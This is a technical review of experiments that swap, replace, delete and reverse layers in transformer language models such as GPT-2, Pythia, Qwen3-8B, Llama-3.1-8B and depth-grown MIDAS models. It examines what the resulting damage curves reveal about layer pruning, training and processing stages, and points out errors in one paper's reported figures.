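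In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping and replacement both do little damage for most neighbouring pairs. The swap distance averages 30% of the replacement distance, compared with 37% or 49% in Qwen, depending on which of Garcia's figures is right. So the relative gap is at least as large in Llama, and the models differ mainly in how much absolute damage replacement does.

Even a low replacement distance doesn't show that two layers are equivalent. In the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, Garcia's lowest replacement distance was 0.036 nats, for layers 4 and 5. A separate test on Wikipedia text compared copying with deletion:

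| Layer removed | Rise in perplexity if its neighbour runs twice | Rise in perplexity if its place stays empty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 5.1% |

Replacing a layer with a copy of its neighbour worked no better than deleting it. The replacement distance is probably low because the model works fairly well without either layer, so it is little evidence that the two do the same job. Showing that one layer can substitute for another requires comparing replacement with deletion.

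Averaging the weights of layers 4 and 5 was far worse, at 1.85 nats. Two layers can have similar effects but very different weights. For example, reordering the units inside an MLP doesn't change its output, so averaging two MLPs may blend unrelated units.

Some of Garcia's GPT-2 distances can't be right as printed. For layers 4 and 5, the average over both directions of replacement is given as 0.00101 nats. KL divergence is never negative, so if the larger of the two values is 0.036, the average must be at least 0.018. The confidence intervals are for the impossible average, so they don't show how precise the 0.036 is. The perplexity figures in the table come from a separate measurement, so this error doesn't affect them.

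The paper's appendix also contradicts Garcia's statement that swaps never did more damage than replacements. In the 152-million-parameter model with GPT-2's method of encoding position, the average over all pairs up to four places apart was 3.42 nats for swaps and 2.58 for replacements. A replacement distance, such as the 2.60 nats for GPT-2's first pair, is therefore probably, but not certainly, an upper limit on the damage from a swap.

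Swapping neighbours still usually did less damage than replacement. The median ratio of swap damage to replacement damage was 0.56 in that model and 0.35 in its counterpart with rotary encoding. For layers three places apart, the ratios rose to 1.24 and 1.16. This makes sense because swapping distant layers puts both in new positions and changes the input to every layer in between, whereas a replacement alters only one position.

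### How the gap changes during training

EleutherAI published copies of the Pythia models from many points in their training. Garcia used five of these for each of two models, from the random starting weights to the final step, and measured how much more damage replacement did than swapping. The figures are averages over neighbouring pairs:

| Model | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
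| Pythia-410M | 0.035 nats | 0.263 nats |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.034 nats | 0.403 nats |

Before training, no layer does anything useful, so overwriting one does little damage. In Garcia's interpretation, training gives each layer a specialised function that its neighbour can't perform, but leaves the order of neighbours fairly flexible.

The growth is very uneven across pairs. After training, the median gap was 0.067 nats in Pythia-1.4B and 0.148 in Pythia-410M, although the larger model had the higher average. The largest gap in Pythia-1.4B was 2.36 nats, for a pair at the edge of the stack, and it accounts for about a quarter of that model's average.

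The gap in nats can also grow without replacement becoming more harmful relative to swapping. If training made both kinds of damage five times as large, the gap would be five times as large too. In two 24-layer models that Garcia trained from scratch, the relative gap narrowed between 5,000 and 30,000 steps. Swap damage rose from 38% to 82% of replacement damage in one model and from 46% to 68% in the other. Pythia-1.4B may behave differently because it is much larger and was trained on far more text, but Garcia doesn't give the corresponding ratios for it.

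Rotary position encoding doesn't seem to cause the gap. When Garcia switched off the rotation in Qwen3-8B, the gap remained in the 12 neighbouring pairs tested and widened in 10 of them. The paper reports p < 0.01 for the widening, but a sign test on 10 out of 12 gives about 0.02 one-sided or 0.04 two-sided. Switching off the rotation also badly damaged the model's predictions, so this is weak evidence about how the normal model works.

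### What the Jacobians can explain

Garcia's Appendix O uses the layers' derivatives to explain why swapping might do less damage than replacement. With *f* and *g* again as the updates of two neighbouring layers, replacing the first layer with a copy of the second introduces an error of roughly

g(x) − f(x).

If the updates and their derivatives all shrink by the same factor, this error shrinks by that factor, but the swap error, roughly g′(x)f(x) − f′(x)g(x), shrinks by its square. Swapping therefore does relatively less damage when the updates are small.

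Garcia also argues that the swap error should be smaller when each layer shrinks every small change in its input. In the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, only layer 20 met this condition on all ten prompts, and in Pythia-410M no layer did.

These magnifications are little help in predicting whether a swap will do less damage than a replacement. As a rough calculation, suppose layers 20 and 21 produce perpendicular updates of length 1, so the replacement error has length √2, or about 1.4. With the average magnifications, the swap error could be as large as 0.75 + 0.82 = 1.57 in GPT-2 and 4.5 + 9.8 = 14.3 in Pythia. Both upper limits are larger than the replacement error, and Pythia's is about ten times larger. Yet in Pythia-410M, swapping neighbours does less damage on average than a replacement.

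The two terms of the swap error must usually either be far below these limits or largely cancel each other. Garcia did not measure the terms, so the appendix shows that the gap is compatible with the layers' derivatives but does not establish what causes the gap.

Garcia also proposes that Pythia's later layers enlarge the error from a replacement. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, provide an indirect check. They deleted each layer except the first and last in six training runs of Pythia-160M, and compared an early checkpoint with the final one. They measured the damage by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence:

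| Measurement | Step 14,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from deleting a layer | 0.072 | 0.122 |
| Size of the missing update relative to the stream | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Damage from disturbances of matched relative size | 0.029 | 0.026 |

Deletion did more damage as training went on, but the updates it removed had also grown. When Tao and colleagues rescaled these updates to the same relative size at both checkpoints, the later layers responded slightly less after training. The growth in damage therefore seems to come from larger updates rather than from later layers becoming more sensitive.

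However, the result depended on the size of the disturbance. The response grew during training at a quarter of the full matched size, but shrank at three-quarters and at full size. A derivative describes very small disturbances, so Garcia's account may hold for small errors but not for errors as large as those caused by a missing layer. Tao and colleagues also tested deletion rather than replacement, and they used a smaller Pythia model.

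### Choosing layers to remove

Removing layers, called pruning, makes a model smaller and faster. Garcia argues that swap distance can show which layers to remove. If swapping two layers does little harm, each layer's update is roughly independent of the other's, so removing the weaker one should do limited damage.

This argument fails for the separate pair in the made-up example. Its two updates are completely independent, but deleting either layer loses everything that layer contributed. Garcia acknowledges that the argument is not a guarantee and relies on experiments instead.

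The main experiment removed layers from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B without retraining, and measured perplexity on 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. One of the comparison methods, SLEB, tests the effect of deleting each layer, removes the one whose absence does the least damage, then tests the remaining layers again before choosing the next.

| How the three layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B: layers removed | Rise in perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B: layers removed | Rise in perplexity |
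|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap distance | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3% |
| Replacement distance | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% | 9, 10, 11 | 39.1% |
| At random | 10, 20, 25 | 17.2% | 14, 19, 22 | 40.4% |
| SLEB | 17, 18, 19 | 11.2% | 10, 11, 25 | 28.3% |

On Qwen, the choice of layers to remove attributed to swap distance was much better than the one attributed to replacement distance. It was also better on film reviews, with a rise of 12.0% compared with 32.5%. On Llama, the two choices tied with each other and with a random set. Pythia-1.4B was more like Qwen, with rises of 63.0% and 110.5%, respectively, after removing three layers.

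The Qwen result is weaker evidence for swap distance than it looks. Garcia got the 10.2% figure by restricting the choice to layers 15 to 21. Removing layers 17, 21 and 26, a more spread-out choice also attributed to swap distance, raised perplexity by 15.3%, which is not much better than the random set.

The chosen layers also don't follow from the published distances. Garcia's stated rule is to score each layer by its lowest distance to any partner, then remove the layers with the lowest scores, never taking two neighbours. In Qwen, layers 25 and 26 have the lowest swap distance, so one of them should go first, but the swap-based choice begins with layer 17, which isn't in any of the five least damaging swaps. Layers 15 and 17 have the lowest replacement distance, but the replacement-based choice begins with layer 32. Several of the sets also contain neighbours, which the rule forbids.

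The experiment shows that removing layers 15, 17 and 20 from Qwen does much less damage than removing layers 28, 31 and 32, but it doesn't show that these layers were chosen by distance. If the rule had been applied as written, the replacement-based selection would have started in the same region as the successful swap-based one.

Garcia's advice for other models has a related problem. The advice is to use the swap ranking when the ratio of swap to replacement is far below 1, and either ranking when the ratio is close to 1. Llama is supposed to be an example of the second case, but its ratio is close to 1 only when calculated from the perplexity rises after pruning. The ratio is 0.30 when calculated from the distances, which are all a user would have before pruning.

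### Does swap distance predict the damage from a deletion?

Garcia also compared the distance for each pair with the damage from deleting whichever of its two layers was easier to lose. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures put the pairs in exactly the same order:

| Model | Correlation for swap distance | Correlation for replacement distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.477 | 0.636 |
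| Qwen3-8B | 0.624 | 0.784 |

Both distances partly predict which layers a model can lose, but replacement distance did better in both models, the reverse of the pruning results. The two findings could be compatible, because a correlation covers every layer, including edge layers that nobody would remove, while pruning depends only on the few layers with the lowest scores.

For the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, the correlation between replacement distance and the damage from removal was −0.229. Garcia describes this as evidence that low distances go with little damage, but a negative correlation means that low distances go with more damage. This result shouldn't count in favour of either distance.

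These results support using swap distance as a rough ranking in some models, but a low distance does not guarantee that either layer can be removed. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) also reports that the pattern of redundancy depends on the architecture, so a ranking method that works on one model may fail on another.

The effects of removing several layers don't simply add up. In the same GPT-2 model, deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, a total of 17.0%, but deleting all three together raised it by 22.3%. Tao and colleagues caution that the effects of deleting layers individually don't establish that a model can safely lose several at once.

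Whether a layer can be removed also depends on the task. Deleting layer 17 from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by only 2.5% and lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from 74.6% to 71.4%. On LAMBADA, the stricter test, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 49.6%. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) found that different measures of importance led to the removal of different layers. When layers were chosen by perplexity, lower perplexity came with little or no improvement in reasoning accuracy, and sometimes with a decline.

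The obvious alternative to a swap test is to delete the layer and measure the result. Testing every layer this way takes only one more run than swapping every neighbouring pair. In Garcia's timing on Qwen3-8B, scoring pairs of layers took 359 seconds, compared with 208 for SLEB. Garcia lists needing no calibration data as an advantage of swap distance, but measuring swap distance also requires text, and SLEB's calibration data was ordinary text. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) favour judging a layer by how much accuracy drops when it is removed.

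## Do training method, task and the number of layers moved change the curve?

All three can change the curve. The training method makes little difference when swapping two single layers, but a large difference when swapping longer runs of layers. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained one model in the ordinary way and others by adding layers during training, then rearranged the layers of each. These models share a final architecture and training text, so comparing them isolates the effect of training method better than comparing GPT-2 with Pythia, which differ in many ways.

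### Growing a model from the middle

A grown model starts training with a few layers and gains more as training goes on, whereas an ordinary model has all its layers from the first step. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a growing method called MIDAS, which divides the model's layers into groups of equal size, copies the middle group and inserts the copy next to the original. An older method copied the last layers instead, but these do a different job from the rest, so a copy of them fits badly inside the model.

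Kapl and colleagues also tested their own variant, LIDAS, which copies the layers around the exact middle of the stack even if they belong to two different groups. When an eight-layer model grows by four layers, the new orders are:

- MIDAS: 1-2-3-4-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-8
- LIDAS: 1-2-3-4-5-6-3-4-5-6-7-8

The copies start with the same weights as the originals and drift apart as training continues.

The largest models have 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers. The grown ones started with four layers and gained four at a time, so all 24 layers descend from the original four. According to the training schedule, layers were last copied at about step 121,000 of 200,000. Until then, the two groups now in the middle, layers 8 to 11 and 12 to 15 (counting from 0), were a single group. Growing took about 78% as much computation as ordinary training.

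The rearrangement tests used LAMBADA and a variable-assignment task. In the simplest kind of variable assignment, a prompt lists lines such as o=23, k=3 and t=13, then asks for the value of o. Harder versions make the model follow a chain, such as h=c, c=e and e=9. Guessing scores 20%. With their layers in the normal order, the models scored as follows:

| | Ordinary | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
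| Loss on new text, in nats | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| LAMBADA | 50.1% | 50.8% | 51.4% |
| Variable assignment (maths version) | 48.8% | 62.0% | 68.8% |

### Swapping longer runs

Kapl and colleagues moved more layers at once by swapping two neighbouring runs of equal length. With runs of two, the order 1-2-3-4-5-6 becomes 1-4-5-2-3-6. They tested runs of one, two, four and eight layers, where swapping runs of one is the ordinary adjacent swap. They published the results as curves, without a table of values.

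Swapping single layers did little damage in any of the models, except near the input. As the swapped runs of layers got longer, the ordinary model's accuracy soon fell, while the grown models lost fairly little even with runs of four. Swapping two runs of eight in the middle reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to chance, but the grown models still did better than that.

Most of this difference would not have shown up in an adjacent-swap curve alone. Swapping longer runs of layers reveals it, but makes it harder to tell where the damage comes from. A 24-layer model has only nine places to swap two adjacent runs of eight, and each swap moves 16 layers, always including layers 8 to 15.

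The grown models probably tolerate swaps partly because their layers were copied. Swapping a group with an exact copy of itself changes nothing, and the groups' feed-forward weights were still similar at the end of training, whereas in the ordinary model the similarity between groups was close to zero. Swapping two runs of four layers in a grown model replaces each layer with one that came from the same original layer. Swapping runs of two does not, so this common origin can't be the whole explanation.

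Kapl and colleagues trained only one 1.7-billion-parameter model with each method, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gap. But grown models with 360 million parameters and 32 layers were also damaged less by the longer swaps than their ordinary counterpart.

A looped model runs the same group of layers repeatedly, so its groups are identical. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) tested one that runs four layers six times, for a total depth of 24. Swapping two neighbouring sets of four layers can't damage this model, because the layer order stays the same. But on both tasks, swapping single layers or sets of two in the middle did much more damage than in the ordinary or LIDAS model. Moving more layers therefore doesn't always do more damage.

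Another looped model had four separate layers at each end and ran four middle layers four times. It tolerated swaps about as well as the ordinary and LIDAS models. This suggests a model needs specialised layers at its ends before its middle can become flexible. But this model also had 12 distinct layers instead of four, which might alone explain the improvement.

### Reversing four layers

In their 2025 experiments, Kapl and colleagues also ran four consecutive layers in reverse order. This disturbs the order in a different way from a run swap:

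| Rearrangement | Layers moved | Pairs of layers in reverse order | Neighbours that still follow each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two single layers | 2 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Swap two runs of two | 4 | 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Swap two runs of four | 8 | 16 | 6 of 7 |
| Swap two runs of eight | 16 | 64 | 14 of 15 |
| Reverse four layers | 4 | 6 | 0 of 3 |

A run swap keeps the order inside each run, so when the runs are long, most layers still come directly after their usual predecessor. After a reversal, none of the reversed layers do.

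In the grown models, reversing four layers did far more damage than swapping two runs of two layers, or even two runs of four. The number of pairs in reverse order can't explain this, since the reversal flips only six pairs and swapping runs of four flips 16. This number may matter more in ordinary models. In Llama 2 7B, reversing the middle layers did more damage than shuffling them randomly, and Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a full reversal puts every pair in the wrong order.

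The result also shows that the damage from several swaps isn't just the sum of the damage from each one. Reversing four layers is the same as swapping two runs of two layers and then swapping the layers within each run, so 1-2-3-4 becomes 3-4-1-2 and then 4-3-2-1. Run swaps and single swaps each do little damage to the grown models, but together they do a lot.

The damage to MIDAS was especially large when the reversal started at layer 6, 10 or 14. Each of these reversals covers the last two layers of one group and the first two of the next.

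The layers within each middle group of MIDAS have distinct roles. Attention adds the least to the residual stream in the first layer of a group and the most in the fourth. Skipping the second layer often changes the third layer's update more than any other. The third layer also directly uses the output of almost every earlier layer, and appears to combine their results.

Kapl and colleagues conclude from the reversals that the order of layers within a group matters. That is probably true, but the location of the worst damage isn't good evidence for it. Reversing layers 4 to 7 puts all six pairs within one group in the wrong order. Reversing layers 6 to 9 gives 4-5-9-8-7-6-10-11, which reverses only two pairs within a group (6 and 7, 8 and 9) and four pairs that span two groups. If only the order within groups mattered, reversing layers 4 to 7 should do more damage than reversing layers 6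 to 9. Running all of one group before the next seems to matter at least as much.

Mixing the groups doesn't fully explain the damage either. Swapping layers 6 and 7 with layers 8 and 9 mixes the same two groups (4-5-8-9-6-7-10-11), but swaps of this length generally did much less damage than reversals. Comparing a swap and a reversal that both start at layer 6 would show how much of the damage comes from reversing the order inside each run.

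### Late layers in ordinary and grown models

Reversing the later layers of the ordinary model did comparatively little damage. Csordás and colleagues ran experiments that suggest why. They skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The second half seems mainly to adjust the prediction for the current token, and small adjustments may work in almost any order.

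Meta's instruction-tuned version of this Llama model showed the same contrast between the two halves. The pattern varies between model families, however. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the early layers seem to make little use of one another's results from earlier tokens, and the model starts combining information across tokens only around layer 40. We might therefore expect its late layers to be less flexible, but Csordás and colleagues did not test reordering.

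Growing a model makes it rely more on its late layers. Kapl and colleagues trained a small adapter for each layer to make a prediction from the residual stream at that depth. On variable assignment, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Reversing late layers in a grown model therefore disrupts computation that still improves its predictions. This is compatible with the grown model's tolerance of run swaps, which leave most of the local order intact.

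### Changes during pretraining

The damage may also depend on how long a model has trained. The evidence on swaps covers only a few models, including Pythia, but Tao and colleagues studied layer deletion in a wider set. They compared five checkpoints each from three OLMo-2 models, SmolLM2 1.7B and Pythia-1.4B. At each checkpoint, they deleted each layer except the first and last, one at a time, and measured how many of the model's top predictions changed.

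The ranking of layers by damage was fairly stable during training, with a median rank correlation of 0.906 between neighbouring checkpoints and 0.675 between the first and last. The amount of damage changed more, and the 20% of layers that changed most accounted for a median of 65.5% of the total change. Average damage rose in most of the models but fell in OLMo-2 7B. If swaps behave the same way, a curve from one checkpoint gives a rough guide to which layers are sensitive later in training, but not to how sensitive they are.

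For three of the models, Tao and colleagues compared encyclopedia text, worked maths problems and code. Sensitivity increased or decreased in largely the same layers for all three, with a median correlation of 0.954 between kinds of text. But on the maths problems, the models were tested with teacher forcing, so they only had to predict each next token of a correct solution, which is much easier than solving the problem.

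### Do harder tasks reveal more damage?

In Kapl and colleagues' run swaps, accuracy generally fell less on LAMBADA than on variable assignment. The scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing scores almost zero on LAMBADA but 20% on variable assignment. For the ordinary model, a 10-point drop would be a fifth of its LAMBADA score but more than a third of its advantage over guessing on variable assignment.

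It is also unclear how much reasoning the variable-assignment test requires. Kapl and colleagues' sample question is of the simplest kind, which the model can answer by finding the right line and copying the number. So the greater damage on this task is only weak evidence that multi-step reasoning is more sensitive to layer order.

Sun and colleagues used more demanding tests on Llama 2 7B. When they reversed the middle layers, skipped them or ran them in parallel, scores fell fastest on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and on ARC's science questions. Scores fell more slowly on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to, and on HellaSwag. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends more on layer order.

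Part of this difference may come from how the model has to answer. HellaSwag supplies the possible endings, while GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. Only the earliest layers mattered much when they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, but deleting middle and later layers also caused large drops when the models had to write their answers.

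The answer format can't explain everything, since ARC is also multiple choice. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) provides better evidence that extra steps matter. Wang and Bagci damaged eight models in seven ways, which included removing random layers but not swapping them, and tested the models on 16 tasks with short answers. Each extra number in a sum made arithmetic more fragile in all 20 cases they compared.

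The answer format also had a large effect. Wang and Bagci describe the decline in each task with an exponential curve whose rate depends on the task and the format. Under random damage, compared with choosing an answer, the rate was typically 1.5 times as high for writing one and 2.5 times as high for writing one in JSON. If a damaged model keeps 80% of its advantage over guessing when it chooses an answer, these rates imply that it would keep about 72% (0.8 to the power 1.5) when it writes one and 57% when it writes one in JSON.

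The same predictable order of failure did not appear in longer tasks, such as writing code or solving problems step by step. Removing individual weights made multi-step reasoning more fragile.

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that the Llama and Qwen models they tested use more layers for harder problems. Neither harder maths problems nor questions with more steps shifted the computation towards later layers. Multi-step tasks may instead be fragile simply because several intermediate results all have to be right.

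Next-token loss is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can still solve such problems after a swap. Even undamaged models with almost the same loss can differ widely in this ability. Saunshi and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, an ordinary one with a loss of 1.841 and a MIDAS model with a loss of 1.844. The MIDAS model scored 43.1% on maths word problems, compared with 34.9% for the ordinary model.

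Slight damage to each token can also add up over a long answer. If a swap changes 1% of a model's top predictions, it would change about two tokens in a 200-token solution, not counting any later changes those two cause. Many such changes would be harmless, but a single wrong digit can make the answer wrong.

Next-token loss does detect some of the damage that hurts task performance. In Song and colleagues' tests, layer 6 of Qwen3-8B was among the layers whose deletion hurt GSM8K most, and in Garcia's tests, deleting it also raised perplexity sharply. Loss is most likely to miss moderate damage in the middle and later layers, where most adjacent swaps look harmless.

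Csordás and colleagues write that earlier studies of skipping, swapping and running layers in parallel all found models generally robust to these changes, except on maths. But Lad and colleagues' swap benchmarks did not include a maths test. A direct check would be to swap each neighbouring pair of layers in one model in turn, then plot both next-token loss and accuracy on maths problems with written-out solutions against depth.

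## Does the damage curve show where stages of processing begin and end?

The published damage curves separate the two ends of a model from its middle, but they show no borders within the middle. Lad and colleagues propose that a language model works in four stages, but they place the borders between them mainly by using other measurements. The swap results support only part of their proposal.

### The four stages

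| Stage | Rough position | Proposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Joining the pieces of words and names into units |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Building features of meaning, such as the sense of an ambiguous word |
| Prediction ensembling | From the midpoint to 85–90% of depth | Turning those features into likely next tokens, with many neurons contributing |
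| Residual sharpening | Last 10–15% | Clearing out features the model no longer needs and ruling out unlikely tokens |

Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis and warn that the boundaries between them are approximate. Several stages can overlap within one layer. The stages also describe averages, so an individual token may be processed differently.

### Joining word pieces and building features

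Tokenizers often split a long word into several pieces, which the model has to group together. Lad and colleagues found that attention in the early layers strongly favours nearby tokens, and that this bias weakens with depth.

They also looked for attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) that specialise in joining the pieces of a word. Their test inputs were 16 tokens long, and in one group the last four tokens formed a single word, such as "refurbishments". On these inputs, a head in layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B made the last piece of the word attend most strongly to the first piece. It did not do this on the comparison inputs.

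This is reasonable evidence that joining happens early, but it doesn't show where joining ends. The bias towards nearby tokens fades gradually, and Lad and colleagues don't specify a layer where the stage ends.

To study feature engineering, they trained probes, simple classifiers that recover one fact from the residual stream at a given depth. These probes predicted whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for example, means different things in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. The peak helps locate the end of feature engineering, but nothing similar marks its beginning, because accuracy is already rising in the early layers. Probes also show only that the information is present in a simple form, and the model may not be using it yet.

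### The border near the midpoint

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at some depth. It skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to the residual stream at that depth.

In the first half of the models, these early predictions stay spread over many tokens. From around the midpoint, their entropy falls steadily, and so does their KL divergence from the final prediction. (Lad and colleagues also describe the divergence as low in the early layers. This is probably a slip, because a divergence that started low would have little room to fall.)

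Counts of prediction and suppression neurons point to the same depth. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's effect on the logit of every token. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a small set of tokens, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a small set. The effects of both types have high kurtosis (a few extreme values), with positive skew for prediction neurons and negative skew for suppression neurons.

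Across the 16 models, prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint, and their density peaks about 85% of the way through the network. The KL divergence falls fastest where their density rises.

The logit lens and the neuron count agree, but they are not fully independent, because both use the final unembedding matrix. If the early layers encode predictions in a form that later layers still have to convert, both measures could fail to detect them.

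Another test supports the name "ensembling". Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell, from 24 tokens of context, whether the next token ends in "-ing". The probes used the activity of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model itself. Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron. This suggests that the neurons work as a group, but it gives little evidence of where the stage begins.

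The updates of swapped layers also stop resembling their neighbours' updates about halfway up the model, and Lad and colleagues take this point as the border between feature engineering and prediction ensembling. Although the measurement comes from swapped models, it compares the directions of updates and doesn't measure damage.

### The border near the end

Prediction neurons become rarer in about the last 10% of the layers. Suppression neurons increase sharply there and outnumber prediction neurons in the final few. Together with the peak at 85%, this puts the border after about 20 to 22 layers in a 24-layer model and about 41 to 43 layers in a 48-layer one.

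Lad and colleagues tested the sharpening idea by repeating each layer in a run of five, so that part of the order became 5-5-6-6-7-7. Repeating layers in the second half of a model made its final predictions more confident than the unaltered model's. Repeating layers at about 80–90% of depth also improved benchmark scores, which fits the idea that these layers remove noise from the prediction.

But the rise in confidence appears throughout the second half, so the experiment separates the two halves of the model better than the last two stages. A run of five layers also covers about a fifth of a 24-layer model, which is too wide to locate a boundary precisely.

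Lad and colleagues also compared the residual stream at different depths using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is close to 1 when two layers arrange the same texts in a similar pattern. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the scores form blocks of similar layers, which they interpret as a sign of stages. Neighbouring layers would score high even without stages, because each layer makes only a limited change to the stream. The blocks are evidence of stages only if similarity drops faster at their edges than inside them.

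### What the damage curve adds

The damage curve is most informative at the input, but its peak there doesn't mark the border between detokenization and feature engineering. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding and think the model joins word pieces immediately afterwards. The damage from swaps therefore drops while detokenization is still happening. They also list extreme sensitivity to swaps and deletions as a signature of detokenization, so that sensitivity isn't independent evidence that the stage exists.

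Deletion damage may be a better guide to the early border because it declines over several layers. In Garcia's experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, described earlier, deleting layer 2 or 3 still did about twice as much damage as deleting layer 11.

The damage curve doesn't match the stages well at the output. Suppression neurons, which define the residual sharpening stage, increase near the end in all the model families, but swapping the last two layers ruins Pythia's predictions and largely preserves GPT-2's. A model can evidently have these neurons without being sensitive to the order of its last two layers.

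Lad and colleagues also cite the robustness of layers after the midpoint as a sign that many overlapping paths contribute to the prediction. But layers before the midpoint are robust to swaps too, so we can't use robustness to tell prediction ensembling from feature engineering.

### What a border should look like

If swaps can detect borders, a pair that straddles a border should do more damage than the pairs on either side of it. Let D(i) be the damage from swapping layers i and i+1. The excess damage at that pair is

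E(i) = D(i) − [D(i−1) + D(i+1)] / 2.

If one stage ends at layer i and another begins at layer i+1, E(i) should be clearly positive. A fair test requires choosing the expected borders in advance, for example from neuron counts, because any curve with 20 or more points has some local peaks. It also requires accounting for the size of each layer's update. The swap error grows with the product of the two sizes, so two unusually large updates could produce a peak even if both layers do the same kind of work.

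Damage might peak at a border between stages because the first layer of the new stage would run before the previous stage had finished, but that layer would miss only one layer's contribution. If feature engineering took ten equally important layers, the first prediction layer would still receive nine-tenths of the features. But swapping the first two layers of the model removes all the processing that normally comes before the second layer. A border should therefore be much less visible in the middle of the stack than at the bottom, even if both borders are real.

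A peak could also appear inside a stage. If one layer looks up a piece of information and the next one uses it, swapping them would do a lot of damage even though they belong to the same stage. The swap measures how much two neighbouring layers depend on their order, not whether they do different kinds of work.

### The search for interior peaks

No published paper reports a swap curve that peaks at a proposed interior border between stages. Lad and colleagues mention no rise in damage near the midpoint of their eight GPT-2 and Pythia curves, although several of their other measures change there.

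In Garcia's results for Llama-3.1-8B, all 31 swaps do less than 0.10 nats of damage. This limits the size of any peak but doesn't rule out a small one. For example, a swap could do 0.04 nats of damage, eight times as much as neighbours at 0.005, and still be below 0.10.

In Pythia-1.4B, the evidence goes against the prediction at the late border. This model has 24 layers, so the 85% point comes after about 20 of them. Layers 19 and 20 (counting from 0) straddle this point, and swapping them does less damage than any other swap in the model. If the border is at 90% instead, the straddling pair is one or two places higher. The damage rises steeply somewhere above layer 20, but the effect of a border there would be hard to distinguish from the general sensitivity of the last layers.

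Qwen3-8B's damage curve has a broad valley instead of a peak, with low-damage swaps concentrated between a little over 40% and about 85% of depth (layers 15 to 30 of 36). The upper edge is close to the proposed late border, but changing Garcia's threshold of 0.10 nats could move the edges by several layers.

### Three explanations for the flat middle

The middle layers change with depth even where the damage curve stays flat. Word-sense information peaks and then declines, prediction neurons appear only from about the midpoint, and Sun and colleagues found that copies of one middle layer cannot replace the others. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation of the flat curve, which is that the middle layers form a single uniform stage.

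Alternatively, the model may have several stages with gradual borders. Prediction neurons become more common between about 50% and 85% of depth, a span of about eight layers in a 24-layer model. A gradual change would be very hard to detect with swaps. If a sharp border added 0.12 nats of damage at one pair, spreading the same change evenly over six pairs would give each a sixth of the error. Since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error, the damage at each pair would rise by only 0.12/36, or about 0.003 nats.

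Borders may also fall at different depths for different tokens. If a border added 0.3 nats of damage for each token, but the borders were spread evenly over 15 pairs of layers, the average damage would be only 0.02 nats higher at each of those pairs. Plotting separate curves for easy and hard tokens could reveal borders that are not visible in the average.

The remaining explanation is that swapping adjacent layers is too weak a test to detect even a sharp border. The grown models that Kapl and colleagues studied allow a rough check, because the training method determines where their groups of layers begin and end.

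### A model with known borders

The 24-layer MIDAS model consists of six groups of four layers. Five adjacent pairs straddle a border between groups: 3 and 4, 7 and 8, 11 and 12, 15 and 16, and 19 and 20. Single swaps did little damage anywhere except near the input, so the damage curve lacks the peaks four layers apart that would reveal these borders. But the order of layers around the borders does affect the model's performance, because the reversals described earlier did the most damage when they covered the borders at layers 8, 12 and 16.

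The groups are also visible in the unaltered model. In each middle group, the cosine similarity between the attention output and the residual stream starts near or slightly below zero, rises to a slightly positive peak in the last layer, and drops again at the next border. This simple measurement therefore shows borders that single swaps missed.

This is good evidence that a model can have real structure even when its swap curve is flat, but MIDAS is an imperfect control. Its groups of layers developed from copies of the same layers and repeat a similar cycle of work, whereas the four proposed stages do different work. Borders between those stages might therefore be easier to detect than borders between MIDAS groups. Kapl and colleagues measured damage by accuracy on two tasks, which could miss a small peak that KL divergence would reveal.

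The roles of the layers within each group also suggest why swaps across group borders might do little damage. The first layer in each group makes a small attention update, and the strongest link between neighbours seems to be between the second and third layers. If a more sensitive measurement found peaks in this model's damage curve, they might therefore fall within the groups rather than at their borders.

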